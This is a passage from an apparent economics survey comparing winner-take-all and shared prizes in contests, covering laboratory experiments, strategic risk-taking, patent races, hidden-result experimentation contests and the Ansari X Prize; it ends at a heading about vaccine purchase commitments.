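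The theory correctly predicted that effort would be highest in the winner-take-all contest. It also predicted equal effort in the lottery and the proportional contest, but students worked 13% harder in the lottery with low noise and 9% harder with high noise. Both differences were statistically significant.

Students also spent far more than predicted in both contests. Each pair divided 100 francs, so a student received 50 on average, and the average cost of effort can be calculated from the payoffs. With low noise, effort cost about 30 francs a round in the lottery and 23 in the proportional contest, compared with a prediction of 12. Payoffs were much less unequal under sharing, with a standard deviation of about 17 francs, compared with 50 in the lottery.

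To find out why, Cason and colleagues had the students compete once for a prize worth nothing. Nearly 60% of them still paid to try to win. Those who spent more on this prize also tended to make more effort in the other contests, and the link was almost twice as strong in the lottery as in the proportional contest.

Pleasure in winning therefore helps explain the difference, but probably not much of it. Average effort for the worthless prize was roughly 18, which, given the strength of the two links, accounts for about one unit of the four-to-six-unit gap between the lottery and the proportional contest. Risk aversion can't explain the rest, because more than 60% of the students were risk-averse and those students held back most in the lottery. Dislike of unequal outcomes had no clear relationship with effort. The preference in the square-root example would produce a gap in the right direction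 for two contestants, but the experiment did not measure it separately.

In most other experiments, people also spent more in lotteries. *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments* (Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, 2014) held predicted effort fixed while changing the prize rule. Sharing the prize brought average effort closer to the prediction and made effort less variable, and convex costs strengthened both effects. However, Dickson and colleagues describe the 2020 results and those of Shupp and others (2013) as seemingly contradictory, and argue that differences in preferences could reconcile them.

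### Who chooses to compete

The students in the 2020 experiment all had the same costs and could not leave. Outside the laboratory, a weaker firm can often do something more profitable than enter a contest it expects to lose.

Suppose firms A, B and C have unit costs of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 and know one another's costs. The table gives their expected profits from a prize of 1, calculated with the equilibrium formulas in Cason and colleagues' 2010 paper. The winner-take-all contest here is an all-pay contest with a single prize.

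| Firm | Share of the proportional prize | Profit, proportional | Profit, winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unit cost 1) | 46% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| B (unit cost 1.2) | 35% | 0.12 | 0 |
| C (unit cost 1.5) | 19% | 0.04 | 0 |

C spends nothing in the winner-take-all contest, and B competes but makes no profit on average. If each firm could earn 0.03 elsewhere, B and C would not want to enter a winner-take-all contest against A, but all three would gain from entering the proportional one. Even in the proportional contest, C would drop out if its unit cost reached 2.2, the sum of A's and B's unit costs.

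The same problem arises among identical firms. Even two of them make no profit in an all-pay contest, so neither would give up a profit elsewhere to compete with the other. When n firms share a prize V proportionally, each makes a profit of V/n², so a prize of 1 attracts five firms that could each earn 0.04 elsewhere.

Cason and colleagues tested entry with a real task, giving students at Purdue five minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could without a calculator. An initial group of 24 students had to compete under both arrangements, and their recorded scores served as the opposition for another 69 students.

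Each of the 69 students chose six times between a piece rate of $0.40 per correct answer and a contest. The contest was winner-take-all in three of the choices and proportional in the other three. Both kinds had four contestants and a $20 prize. Before choosing, students saw how many problems their three opponents had solved when working for the piece rate.

| Opponents | Entered winner-take-all | Entered proportional |
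|---|---|---|
| One outstanding scorer | 7% | 51% |
| A stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| A weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| All matches | 41% | 62% |

The contrast was greatest when students faced one outstanding scorer. A student in those groups had little chance of finishing first but could still earn a reasonable share of a proportional prize, because the other two opponents were usually weak. Across all choices, a high score by the best opponent discouraged students from entering winner-take-all contests, while a high average score discouraged them from entering proportional ones.

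Students entered the proportional contests 129 times and solved 1,509 problems, compared with 85 entries and 1,077 problems in the winner-take-all contests. Sharing the prize therefore raised the total number of problems solved by 40%. The extra entrants were mostly weaker students. The strongest students entered both kinds of contest at similar rates, and the prize format did not significantly affect how many problems a given student solved.

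People who stayed out of the contest also solved problems, for the piece rate. Counting their work, participants solved nearly the same number of problems in total: 2,580 when offered the proportional contest and 2,517 when offered the winner-take-all contest. Sharing the prize mainly moved work into the contest. A sponsor that wants more research on a neglected disease would welcome such a shift, but the benefit to society also depends on what the new entrants would otherwise have done.

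### More effort from each, or more entrants

Winner-take-all produced the most effort in the 2020 study, where people had to compete. Sharing the prize produced more total effort in the 2010 study because more people chose to compete. These results are compatible because total effort depends on both the number of entrants and how much effort each one makes.

The 2010 experiment may understate the advantage of winner-take-all among people already competing. Students doing sums for five minutes probably work close to their limit however the prize is divided. Participants in the 2020 experiment bought effort with money, so they could easily choose less of it. Their average effort was 28% lower under sharing than under winner-take-all with low noise, and 17% lower with high noise. To make up for this, sharing would have to attract 38% more entrants of similar ability with low noise, or 21% more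 with high noise. In the 2010 experiment, sharing attracted 52% more entrants, though they were somewhat weaker on average.

That increase depended on how strong the opponents were. Cason and colleagues matched students against a stronger group or an outstanding scorer two-thirds of the time, so sharing the prize could often draw in people who would otherwise have stayed out. Against weaker opponents, almost everyone entered both kinds of contest. Sharing is therefore most likely to raise total effort when one firm is well ahead and others could still contribute something useful. If all the capable firms are evenly matched and already committed, sharing can attract few new entrants and will probably reduce total effort.

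The experiment also prevented crowding, because every entrant faced exactly three recorded scores and one student's decision to enter did not shrink anyone else's share. In a real contest, each new firm reduces the effort of the others. When a fourth identical firm joins three in the proportional contest, effort per firm falls from 0.22 to 0.19, although total effort rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

### From students to firms

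The prize was worth $2.50 a round in the 2020 experiment and $20 in the 2010 one. Dickson and colleagues argue that small stakes may explain why contestants overspend in laboratories. If contestants value winnings by their square root and effort has a constant unit cost, a prize 100 times as large produces only ten times as much effort, so spending as a share of the prize falls by 90%. This would also help explain the Tullock paradox, which is that lobbyists often spend very little compared with the value of the favours they seek.

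The amount of overspending in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how much firms will spend. The comparisons between prize arrangements are more likely to apply to firms, since Cason and colleagues note that contest experiments generally confirm the direction of predicted effects even when the predicted amounts are wrong. But the gap between the lottery and the proportional contest may depend on feelings about winning and losing that matter less to a firm. A large company with many projects can be almost neutral about the risk of any one of them, but a start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost cannot.

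People are prone to overconfidence, and firms may well be too. In the 2010 experiment, 36% of entries were mistakes, because the student could have expected to earn more from the piece rate. Only 8.5% of decisions to stay out were mistakes. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models contestants who overestimate how much their effort affects the outcome. In this model, greater overconfidence always leads to more entrants. It raises effort when mild relative to the number of contestants but lowers effort when severe, and it can make total spending exceed the prize.

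To divide a prize proportionally, a sponsor has to measure how much each entrant achieved, not just identify who did best. This is simple for sums solved or tonnes of grain, but much harder for a new scientific idea. In a market, sales provide this measure automatically, although they may not reflect technical quality.

American poultry processors use proportional contests to encourage their suppliers to cut costs. Zheng and Vukina studied a company that switched from rank-based to proportional contests in 1984 and, as Cason and colleagues report, estimated that performance improved. This suggests that proportional rewards can work with real businesses and larger stakes. However, the study covers only one company, and its suppliers were producing a familiar good whose costs the company could measure, not competing to invent something new.

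## Why a single large prize encourages risky choices

Suppose three engine builders enter a competition in which the design with the highest score wins the only prize. Two have submitted designs that scored 80 and 60. The third can submit a proven design that is certain to score 70, or an experimental one that has an even chance of scoring 100 or 40. Both score 70 on average, but only the experimental design can beat 80, so its expected winnings are half the prize and the proven design's are zero.

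| Arrangement | Proven design | Experimental design |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Proportional shares | 0.33 | 0.32 |

When only first place pays, a losing score of 70 earns no more than a losing score of 40, so the builder loses nothing by risking the lower score. When second place pays as much as first, 70 points already earn the full reward, and a gamble can only put it at risk. Proportional sharing slightly discourages the gamble, because rising from 70 to 100 adds less to the builder's share than falling to 40 takes away.

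Economists call this strategic risk-taking: a contestant chooses how variable its result will be, separately from how hard it works.

### Choosing effort and risk together

In the model by Kim and colleagues, each firm chooses a costly effort and then adds any random noise it likes, as long as the noise averages zero and output never falls below zero. A firm that makes an effort of 0.4 can settle for an output of exactly 0.4, take an even chance of 0 or 0.8, or take a one-in-ten chance of 4 and otherwise get 0. Adding noise takes no extra effort, but a firm has to make more effort if it wants a better chance of a high output without a greater chance of a low one.

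Predictable outputs can't last in this contest. If all three firms produced exactly 0.4, one of them could aim for 0.404 and accept a 1% chance of producing nothing. Its average output would stay the same, but it would win 99% of the time instead of a third of the time. Firms therefore spread their outputs over a range until each extra unit of output adds the same amount to a firm's expected winnings. Further gambles within that range then don't change its expected winnings.

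A firm can vary its output by varying its effort, or by keeping effort fixed and gambling on the design. Gambling is cheaper when costs are convex, while varying effort is cheaper when they are concave.

In the model, a firm's "virtual cost" is the effective cost of an output when the firm always uses the cheaper method. Kim and colleagues show that the virtual cost curve is always straight or concave, even when the cost of effort is convex. Firms that can gamble on output don't need to vary their effort when that is expensive, so sharing the prize loses the advantage it had under convex costs.

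With convex costs, every split now produces the same effort. Winner-take-all still produces the most effort when costs are concave, or when the cost curve changes once between concave and convex, in either direction. Kim and colleagues have not proved this for more complicated curves, but they have found no counterexample.

The tie under convex costs depends on risk being free. If gambling costs even a little, winner-take-all produces the least effort because it encourages the most gambling. If reliability costs money instead, as in manufacturing, where firms pay to reduce errors, winner-take-all produces the most effort. Research projects could fit either description, since an untried approach may need unusual equipment, but making any new product work consistently also takes a lot of testing.

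### Equal effort, twice the spread

The three-firm example with a cost of x² shows how much the split can matter even when it leaves effort unchanged. Each firm expects to win 1/3 of the prize from an average output of x. Its expected winnings rise in proportion to its output, so one more unit of output is worth 1/(3x) of the prize. The next unit of effort costs 2x. Setting the two equal gives x = 0.408.

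| Outcome | (1, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of each firm | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Standard deviation of output | 0.365 | 0.183 |
| Highest possible output | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Expected best of the three outputs | 0.735 | 0.551 |
| Expected worst of the three outputs | 0.122 | 0.245 |
| Chance that a firm produces less than 0.1 | 29% | 9% |

A single prize is better for a buyer who will use only the best design. The expected best output is a third higher than when the top two firms share the prize, although the firms work no harder. About 29% of outputs under winner-take-all exceed 0.61, a level no firm can reach under sharing.

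A winner-take-all prize is worse for anyone who depends on all three firms. If an output below 0.1 counts as a failure, at least one firm fails 64% of the time under winner-take-all, compared with 23% under a shared prize. A city that has hired the three firms to run separate bus routes would therefore have good reason to prefer the shared prize.

Gambling also saves the firms money. In the winner-take-all version, each firm makes an average effort of 0.50 and earns no profit if the firms can't choose their risks. Being able to choose them halves each firm's spending and leaves it a profit of 1/6. The buyer's expected best result falls only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.735, compared with a drop from 0.67 to 0.55 under the shared prize.

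Kim and colleagues point out that a sponsor may care about variability as well as the average. A public science agency that wants to support a wide range of research might accept a weaker best result in return for fewer failures. That trade-off depends on the sponsor's aims, not on the shape of the firms' costs. When costs are concave at first and then convex, winner-take-all often produces the best top entry, but Kim and colleagues could not show that it always does, so even a sponsor that wants only the best result can't always rely on a single prize.

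### Letting people choose their own odds

*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) studies risk on its own. Every contestant has the same fixed average performance and can choose any spread around it, as long as performance never falls below zero. Contestants choose a wider spread whenever the prizes become more unequal, with inequality measured by how much each prize exceeds the lowest one.

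Measuring from the lowest prize matters because raising that prize can encourage risk-taking. Suppose four contestants compete for prizes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the organiser moves 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one, making the prizes 3.25, 3, 2 and 1.75. Third place now pays only 0.25 more than last place, so contestants have less reason to avoid coming last and take more risk, even though the prizes look more equal.

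Fang and colleagues tested the theory on 336 students at Wuhan University in 2023. Each student built a probability distribution by placing 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50. A marker on a score of 20 used 20 points, and the 900 points available allowed an average score of 9. A cautious student could put every marker on 9, while a bold one could put 75 markers on 0 and 25 on 36.

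The computer then drew a score for each student from the chosen distribution and awarded prizes by rank. Students played 20 rounds in fixed groups, with one prize arrangement per group, and the experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random. The table gives the standard deviation of the distributions that students built in the four-person contests.

| Prizes, first to last | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation |
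|---|---|---|
| 370, 10, 10, 10 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 270, 90, 30, 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 190, 130, 70, 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 150, 140, 100, 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 130, 130, 130, 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The observed order matches the theory, although the differences between the second and third rows and between the last two rows were not statistically significant. Students under the two steepest arrangements gambled less than predicted, but they came closer to the predictions with experience. The difference between winner-take-all and equal prizes for the top three was 5.4 over all rounds and 5.9 over the last ten, compared with a predicted 6.8.

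Under winner-take-all, students tended to choose gambles with many low scores and a few very high ones. When only the last-place student lost, they chose gambles with mostly fairly good scores and a small chance of a very poor one.

Students also took more risk when they faced more rivals. With one prize of 370 and a consolation prize of 10 for everyone else, the standard deviation was 6.2 in contests between two students and 9.2 in contests between four. The model by Kim and colleagues gives a similar result when firms choose their effort as well as their risk. If a fourth firm joins the winner-take-all contest with cost x², each firm's effort falls from 0.408 to 0.354. But the standard deviation of output rises from 0.365 to 0.401, and the expected best output rises from 0.735 to 0.808.

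Fang and colleagues predicted that students would choose more spread when three two-person contests were merged into one six-person contest with three winners. Students in the larger contest instead chose slightly less, though the difference was not significant.

The experiment is good evidence that people respond to prizes in the predicted direction when they can adjust their risk easily and without penalty. It does not test the claim about effort, because the students could not raise their average score by working harder. Fang and colleagues also cite some evidence from business, a study by Min Kim of mutual funds, which compete for investors' money partly through performance rankings. Between 2000 and 2008, the rewards for topping the rankings became less steep and funds took less risk. Other things also changed in those years, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

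### Gambling makes the best contestant harder to identify

Sponsors sometimes use a contest to find a good partner, such as a laboratory to fund for the next decade. They then care more about the winner's ability than about the winning entry, so an entrant who wins mainly by luck is a disappointment.

*Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) models contestants who are either strong or weak and know only their own type. Strong contestants have a higher average performance, but both types can gamble. Suppose that half of all potential contestants are strong, that their average performance is four times that of weak ones, and that there is one prize. A weak contestant can match a strong one's performance a quarter of the time by accepting a performance of zero the rest of the time.

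With two contestants, a weak one does better by competing only against other weak ones than by imitating a strong one. It wins 25% of the time, because its rival is also weak in half of all contests and it wins half of those, while imitation would give it only a 19% chance. With three contestants, weak ones start to gamble on imitation, which would win 15% of contests. Competing only against other weak contestants now wins just 8%, because both rivals are weak only a quarter of the time.

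Their gambling limits how much the sponsor gains from adding contestants. The winner is strong 75% of the time with two contestants and 80% with three. With ten, it is still 80%, although at least one of the ten is strong 99.9% of the time. If the luck were outside the contestants' control, adding contestants would keep making a strong winner more likely, as Fang and Noe note, citing earlier work by Ryvkin.

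Admitting more contestants can lower the quality of the winner if the newcomers are weaker on average than the existing contestants. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) had already found that limiting the number or the quality of contestants can improve selection. Fang and Noe add that an organiser may do better by choosing more winners, including some who are probably undeserving, because weak contestants gamble less when the target is easier.

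A larger field and a single prize therefore suit a sponsor who wants one outstanding design and doesn't mind who made it, but they are much less suitable for a sponsor who treats the result as proof of lasting ability.

### Why leaders play safe and laggards gamble

A firm that is behind can win only if something unusual happens. Suppose firm A leads firm B by 10 points with one stage left, and only the winner receives a prize. Each firm's progress in that stage follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 5 points under a safe approach and 20 under a risky one. The average is the same under both approaches. The table gives A's chance of winning.

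| | B plays safe | B gambles |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 92% | 69% |
| A gambles | 69% | 64% |

B has a better chance of winning if it gambles, whatever A does, and A has a better chance if it plays safe, whatever B does. The likely outcome is that only B gambles, which raises B's chance of winning from 8% to 31%.

Several models of longer races reach the same conclusion. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one in a race with no fixed end. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that, in a two-stage patent race, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path, while the leader invests more. The pattern also holds in many contests with several rounds or with handicaps, although *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*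 finds cases in which moderate risk is best.

Competitors may gamble even when they are not behind. In Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, patient rivals play safe when they are far enough ahead and gamble when they are far enough behind, but both may gamble when the lead is small. In the model by Kim and colleagues, identical firms also gamble, although none of them starts behind.

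Rivals may also prefer more risk because it lets them make less effort. Hans Hvide showed in 2002 that contestants who choose both effort and risk can end up with high risk and little effort. Suppose two identical firms in a tournament like Lazear and Rosen's choose their risks before their efforts, and effort x costs x². Doubling the spread of luck halves each firm's effort and cuts its cost by three-quarters, while each still wins half the time. A leader could also prefer more risk if it saved more on effort than it lost through a lower chance of winning.

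A second prize can make a trailing contestant cautious. The engine builder with the proven design was behind the leader, but it preferred to protect second place when second place carried a prize. In earlier models, which allowed only symmetric gambles, this effect was abrupt. Contestants took as much risk as possible if fewer than half of them could win, and none if more than half could. Fang and colleagues find that the change is gradual when contestants can choose lopsided gambles, such as a small chance of a huge success.

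Finally, firms act on where they think they stand. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, show that overconfident contestants may take less risk than realistic ones, because they believe they are ahead and want to protect their lead. They may also work harder as a result. A lagging firm that wrongly believes it is ahead could therefore take less risk than its position warrants.

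### The same approach or a different one

Research teams also choose how closely to follow their rivals. Suppose two firms are looking for a treatment, and each can pursue either approach P, which has a 60% chance of working, or approach Q, which has a 40% chance. The approaches succeed or fail independently. If an approach works, it works for every firm using it, and if both firms succeed, each has an even chance of winning the only prize.

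If both pursue P, each wins 30% of the time. A firm that switched to Q would win in the 16% of cases where only Q works and in half of the 24% where both approaches work, for a total of 28%. So neither firm wants to switch, but patients would be better off if one did, because the chance of finding a treatment would rise from 60% to 76%.

The second firm on P does not raise the chance of a discovery. Its 30% chance of winning comes entirely from reducing its rival's chance, but a prize won this way is worth as much to the firm as any other. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argued more generally in 1987 that competing firms tend to choose research projects that are too similar.

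A single prize still gives firms some reason to choose different approaches, because a firm that succeeds alone is certain to win. In the example, one firm would switch to Q if Q's chance of working were above 43%. If the sponsor instead paid half the prize to each firm that succeeded, whether or not its rival also succeeded, both would pursue P as long as it was even slightly more likely to work. Winner-take-all therefore produces more variety than separate payments for success, but less than patients would want.

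Duplication is less wasteful if two teams can try the same approach and get different results. A second team may succeed where the first made a mistake, so the public gains something from having both teams work on the more promising approach.

The choice changes again when one firm is ahead and will win if both firms succeed or both fail. If the leader pursues P, the laggard can never overtake it by also pursuing P, but has a 16% chance of doing so with Q. Even an approach with a 10% chance of working would be better for the laggard than copying the leader. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, finds that laggards accept less promising paths for this reason, and that leaders tend to pull further ahead as a result.

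The leader instead benefits from copying the laggard. If it could see the laggard move to Q and follow at once, it would be certain to win, so the laggard has good reason to keep its approach secret. A leader that copies may abandon the more promising approach just to protect its position.

Firms can choose different approaches even when none has a lead. *Endogenous technology choice in contests* (Klunover, 2026) studies a lottery contest in which identical contestants choose between an old technology with a certain return on effort and a new one whose return is uncertain but the same on average. In equilibrium, only some of them adopt the new technology.

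### Risk to oneself and risk to others

The gambles in these models are fair in the sense that a firm that raises its chance of an excellent result also raises its chance of a poor one. The poor result affects only the firm, which at worst produces nothing. A firm that endangers other people may not increase its own chance of a poor result at all.

A leader that "plays safe" in the sense used by contest theory can still endanger people, while a laggard's long shot can be harmless. Suppose one locomotive builder tries an untested boiler that may fail to raise steam, and another fastens down the safety valve on a conventional boiler, which makes the engine faster but could kill spectators. The first builder takes a large risk with its own result but puts lives at very little risk. The second may have made its result both better and more predictable, at least for the length of the race.

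Sharing the prize would not necessarily stop the second builder from fastening down the valve. The builder still has a reason to do it if a faster engine earns a larger share and the builder doesn't have to compensate the victims. Liability or inspection would address that problem more directly than splitting the prize differently.

The two kinds of risk overlap when an accident would also put the firm out of the contest. A builder whose boiler explodes before the finish loses the prize money it could otherwise have expected. If only first place pays and the builder is well behind, that expected prize money is almost nothing. If second place pays half the prize and the builder is likely to come second, an explosion would cost it nearly half the prize, so it has a selfish reason not to tamper with the valve.

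## Patents, innovation contests and purchase commitments

A patent is the most familiar winner-take-all prize in technology. It normally lasts 20 years from the application, and a rival that makes the same invention independently a month later usually can't sell it. Most sponsors of innovation prizes have also paid only the first to succeed. Large buyers, such as armies and vaccine funds, have more often divided their money among several suppliers.

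### The race for a single patent

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, models a race in which each firm makes one payment at the start. The payment buys a rate of discovery, h, and the date of discovery is random. A firm with a rate of 0.1 a year would take ten years on average if it worked alone. The first firm to succeed receives a patent worth V and the others receive nothing. If a firm pays x, its rivals' rates add up to a, and the interest rate is r, its expected profit is

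V·h/(h + a + r) − x.

Without the interest rate r, this formula would give the profit in a lottery contest. The rate enters the formula as another rival would, because a late prize is worth less than an early one.

Suppose firms A and B are racing for a patent worth $100 million. Both have a success rate of 0.1, the interest rate is 5%, and A can double its success rate by spending another $10 million.

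| | A's rate is 0.1 | A's rate is 0.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the invention | 5 years | 3.3 years | −1.7 years |
| A's expected winnings ($ million) | 40.0 | 57.1 | +17.1 |
| B's expected winnings ($ million) | 40.0 | 28.6 | −11.4 |
| Combined winnings ($ million) | 80.0 | 85.7 | +5.7 |

Firm A spends the $10 million because it gains $17.1 million by doing so, but two-thirds of that gain is taken from firm B. The earlier invention is worth only $5.7 million to the two firms together, so after the $10 million cost they are $4.3 million worse off. Loury shows that every firm in the race has this incentive, so each invests more than would be best for the group. Too many firms may also enter, because a newcomer ignores the winnings it takes from the others.

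In Loury's model, a firm pays for its whole research programme even if it loses early. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) reformulates the model so that firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. An extra rival makes each firm invest less in Loury's model but more in Lee and Wilde's, because spending fast is less costly when the race will end sooner. Both models predict overinvestment.

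"Overinvestment" here is judged against what the patent is worth to the firms, but customers and other inventors benefit too. If the invention in the example were worth $200 million to society, getting it sooner would be worth $11.4 million, and A's extra $10 million would be well spent. Doraszelski's *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2008) cites case studies by Edwin Mansfield and others of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median return was 56% a year for society and 25% for the innovating firm. Races can also make success more likely when inventors have different ideas, as Suzanne Scotchmer argued in a passage quoted in IPdigIT's *Patent races pros and cons* (2014). But some patents are worth more to their owners than to society, for example when a firm patents every alternative to its own product to keep rivals out. The models therefore show why firms might spend too much, but not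 whether firms in a given industry do.

About 10–11% of all patents, and 16% of those in computing, come from close races, according to IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020). Losers were almost three times as likely as winners to abandon their invention, and those that continued had to find technical routes around the winner's patent. Winners did 14% more follow-up work. Firms in the most contested fields obtained 53% more patents, but they seemed to patent in smaller steps, so their output of useful inventions may have risen by much less. Promising fields probably attract both races and research, so it is hard to know how much of the extra patenting the races caused.

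### Should the runner-up get anything?

Doraszelski studies a two-firm race like Lee and Wilde's, but lets the loser earn something, for instance by imitating the winner. The table gives the average waiting times implied by the research efforts in two of his examples. "Coordinating" means choosing the efforts that maximise the firms' combined profit.

| Payment to winner and loser | Average wait if firms compete | Average wait if firms coordinate |
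|---|---|---|
| 0.23 and 0 | 3.0 years | 5.9 years |
| 0.23 and 0.23 | 6.9 years | 3.9 years |

In a race between two firms, both rush if the loser gets nothing, but each would rather let the other do the work if the loser gets as much as the winner. The firms invest more than would maximize their combined profit if losing is worse than still being in the race, and less if losing is better.

Overinvestment alone is not a good reason to share the prize, because a smaller single prize would also reduce it. In Doraszelski's model, if an invention is worth 0.23 in total, firms make the best level of effort when the winner gets 0.112 and the loser nothing, and the same effort when the winner gets 0.158 and the loser 0.073. A legislator worried only about wasteful racing could shorten patents instead.

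The stronger argument for sharing is that, after the race, two sellers usually charge less than one. Stephen Maurer and Scotchmer argued in 2002 for an independent-invention defence, which would let a firm sell an invention it had made without copying. Patent holders would then have a reason to license their inventions widely, at lower prices, before others reinvented them. Emeric Henry has proposed a narrower version, called runner-up patents, in which later inventors share the patent only if they succeed within a set time after the first.

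Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, argue that sharing the prize can turn the race into a waiting game and reward firms for spending money to develop something that already exists. In their model, which includes both effects, winner-take-all is better in a broad range of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

In a rough calculation, letting two firms instead of one sell a patented product adds about 10% to its lifetime value to society, but that gain would disappear if sharing delayed the invention by two years. The calculation assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, production costs nothing, and the sellers compete by choosing how much to make. Two sellers would then earn 11% less between them than a monopolist, while society's total benefit would be 19% higher each year until the patent expired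 and other firms could enter. The lifetime figure assumes a 20-year patent and 5% interest.

The delay could be much longer. Each of the two sellers earns 44% of what a monopolist would. If both firms in Doraszelski's race were sure of earning that amount, win or lose, the average wait under his formulas would be about 11 years instead of three. This is the worst case, because it assumes the loser gets the invention free, whereas under an independent-invention defence the runner-up has to pay for its own research.

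The choice therefore depends largely on how much the second invention costs compared with the first. If they cost about the same, a firm saves little by waiting for a rival to invent first, and the defence mainly lowers prices. If the first product reveals most of the answer, reinvention is cheap and the defence works much like permission to copy. Winner-take-all is then better unless the invention would have arrived almost as soon without it. This may be why, in Denicolò and Franzoni's model, winner-take-all does better in highly innovative industries, where delay does the most harm.

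### When nobody knows whether the problem can be solved

The firms in these races know that someone will eventually succeed. A firm looking for a new kind of antibiotic doesn't know this, and each rival's failure is a reason to think the problem has no solution. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) ask how a sponsor should divide a fixed prize, and whether it should announce successes as they happen, to make at least one success as likely as possible.

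This example, adapted from a laboratory experiment described below, shows how the two choices interact. Two firms compete for a $40 million prize. There is an 80% chance that the problem is solvable, and if it is, each attempt has a 75% chance of success. An attempt costs $7 million, and each firm can make one this year and, if that fails, another next year. Under winner-take-all, the earliest success takes the prize, and firms that succeed in the same year split it. Under equal sharing, every firm that succeeds in either year gets the same amount.

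Both firms try in the first year under all four arrangements. The table shows what a firm that failed can expect to win from a second attempt, assuming its rival would also try again after failing.

| Arrangement | What the firm knows about its rival | Expected winnings | Does it try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, winner-take-all | The rival failed | $3.75 million | No |
| Public, equal sharing | The rival failed | $3.75 million | No |
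| Public, equal sharing | The rival succeeded | $15 million | Yes |
| Hidden, winner-take-all | Nothing | $2.3 million | No |
| Hidden, equal sharing | Nothing | $8 million | Yes |

In the public winner-take-all contest, two failures reduce the chance that the problem is solvable from 80% to 20%. Even if a firm expected its rival to give up, a second attempt would bring in only $6 million on average, so both firms stop.

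When results are hidden, a firm that has failed thinks there is a 37.5% chance that its rival succeeded. If it did, the problem is certainly solvable, and under equal sharing another attempt has a 75% chance of earning $20 million. This possibility raises the firm's expected winnings to $8 million, so it continues. Under winner-take-all, hiding results doesn't help, because a rival that succeeded has already taken the money. Sharing the prize without hiding results only encourages a second attempt after the rival has succeeded, when the sponsor no longer needs one.

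Hiding results and sharing the prize raises the chance of at least one success from 75% to 79.7%, close to the maximum of 80%. It also adds $5.6 million to the firms' expected research costs, some of which a firm spends on a problem its rival has already solved. Each extra innovation therefore costs about $120 million in research, three times the prize. Halac and colleagues note more generally that a sponsor that counts the firms' costs should prefer the hidden contest only if the innovation is worth much more than the prize the sponsor can afford.

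In the full model with two rivals, hidden sharing is better exactly when a firm that knew its rival had succeeded would keep working for half the prize. With more rivals, the sponsor may do best to wait until a certain number have succeeded before announcing it. That number is the largest group that could share the prize and still leave each member enough reason to try. These results cover contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one.

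In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) tested the two-period version on 56 people at the University of Alaska Anchorage, most of them undergraduates. Participants tried to draw a green poker chip worth $40 from a bag that might contain none, and received $6 for each draw they declined. In line with the theory, when a draw from a bag with green chips had a 75% chance of success, the share of people who tried again was 60 percentage points higher in the hidden shared contest than in the public winner-take-all contest after two failures.

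When the chance was 25%, the theory favoured the public contest, but Deck and Kimbrough found no significant difference. Participants also tried again under hidden winner-take-all rules much more often than predicted. The experiment is clearer evidence for hiding failures than for the exact rule on when to share. It also used small stakes and simple odds, whereas a research team must judge whether a failure means that the problem is impossible.

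A sponsor can hide results only if contestants' successes are not otherwise visible. Hiding results was feasible in Netflix's $1 million contest for better film recommendations, launched in 2006, because Netflix tested entries on its own private data. It is much harder when the winner immediately starts selling a product. Until 2013, the first to invent could claim a US patent even if someone else applied earlier, and Halac and colleagues suggest that this system was closer to a hidden, shared contest. Inventors could delay their applications, and disputes over who was first often ended with the rivals licensing their patents to each other. But delay also keeps useful knowledge from other researchers, and the model does not account for this.

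### The Ansari X Prize

The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first privately financed team to carry three people, or one person and the weight of two more, 100 kilometres above the Earth and repeat the flight with the same craft within two weeks. The organisers announced it in 1996, and 26 teams entered. Mojave Aerospace Ventures, led by the designer Burt Rutan and funded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, won in October 2004 with SpaceShipOne. No other team reached space before the prize was due to expire at the end of that year.

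Allen spent about $25 million, and the organisers estimated that the teams together spent more than $100 million. Firms interested only in a $10 million prize would not knowingly spend ten times that amount between them, so the entrants must have been overconfident or wanted something else as well. Cohen, Kaplan and Sela note in *Optimal rewards in contests* that the winners also gained a contract with Virgin, which used their technology to start the space tourism company Virgin Galactic. Fame and the pleasure of building a spacecraft probably mattered too.

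The case shows that a sponsor can attract far more private money than it pays out if the target is easy to verify and success brings other rewards. It is weak evidence on whether winner-take-all worked better than another arrangement would have, because no similar contest offered a second prize and some teams might have built their craft anyway. It was also a poor test of prizes for research into the unknown, since an American military research aircraft, the X-15, had flown above 100 kilometres in 1963. The open question was whether a small private team could do the same cheaply, and one success was enough to show that it could.

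Virgin Galactic did not fly its first commercial customers to the edge of space until 2023, almost 19 years after SpaceShipOne won the prize. The prize paid for a demonstration and did not require the winner to keep flying.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

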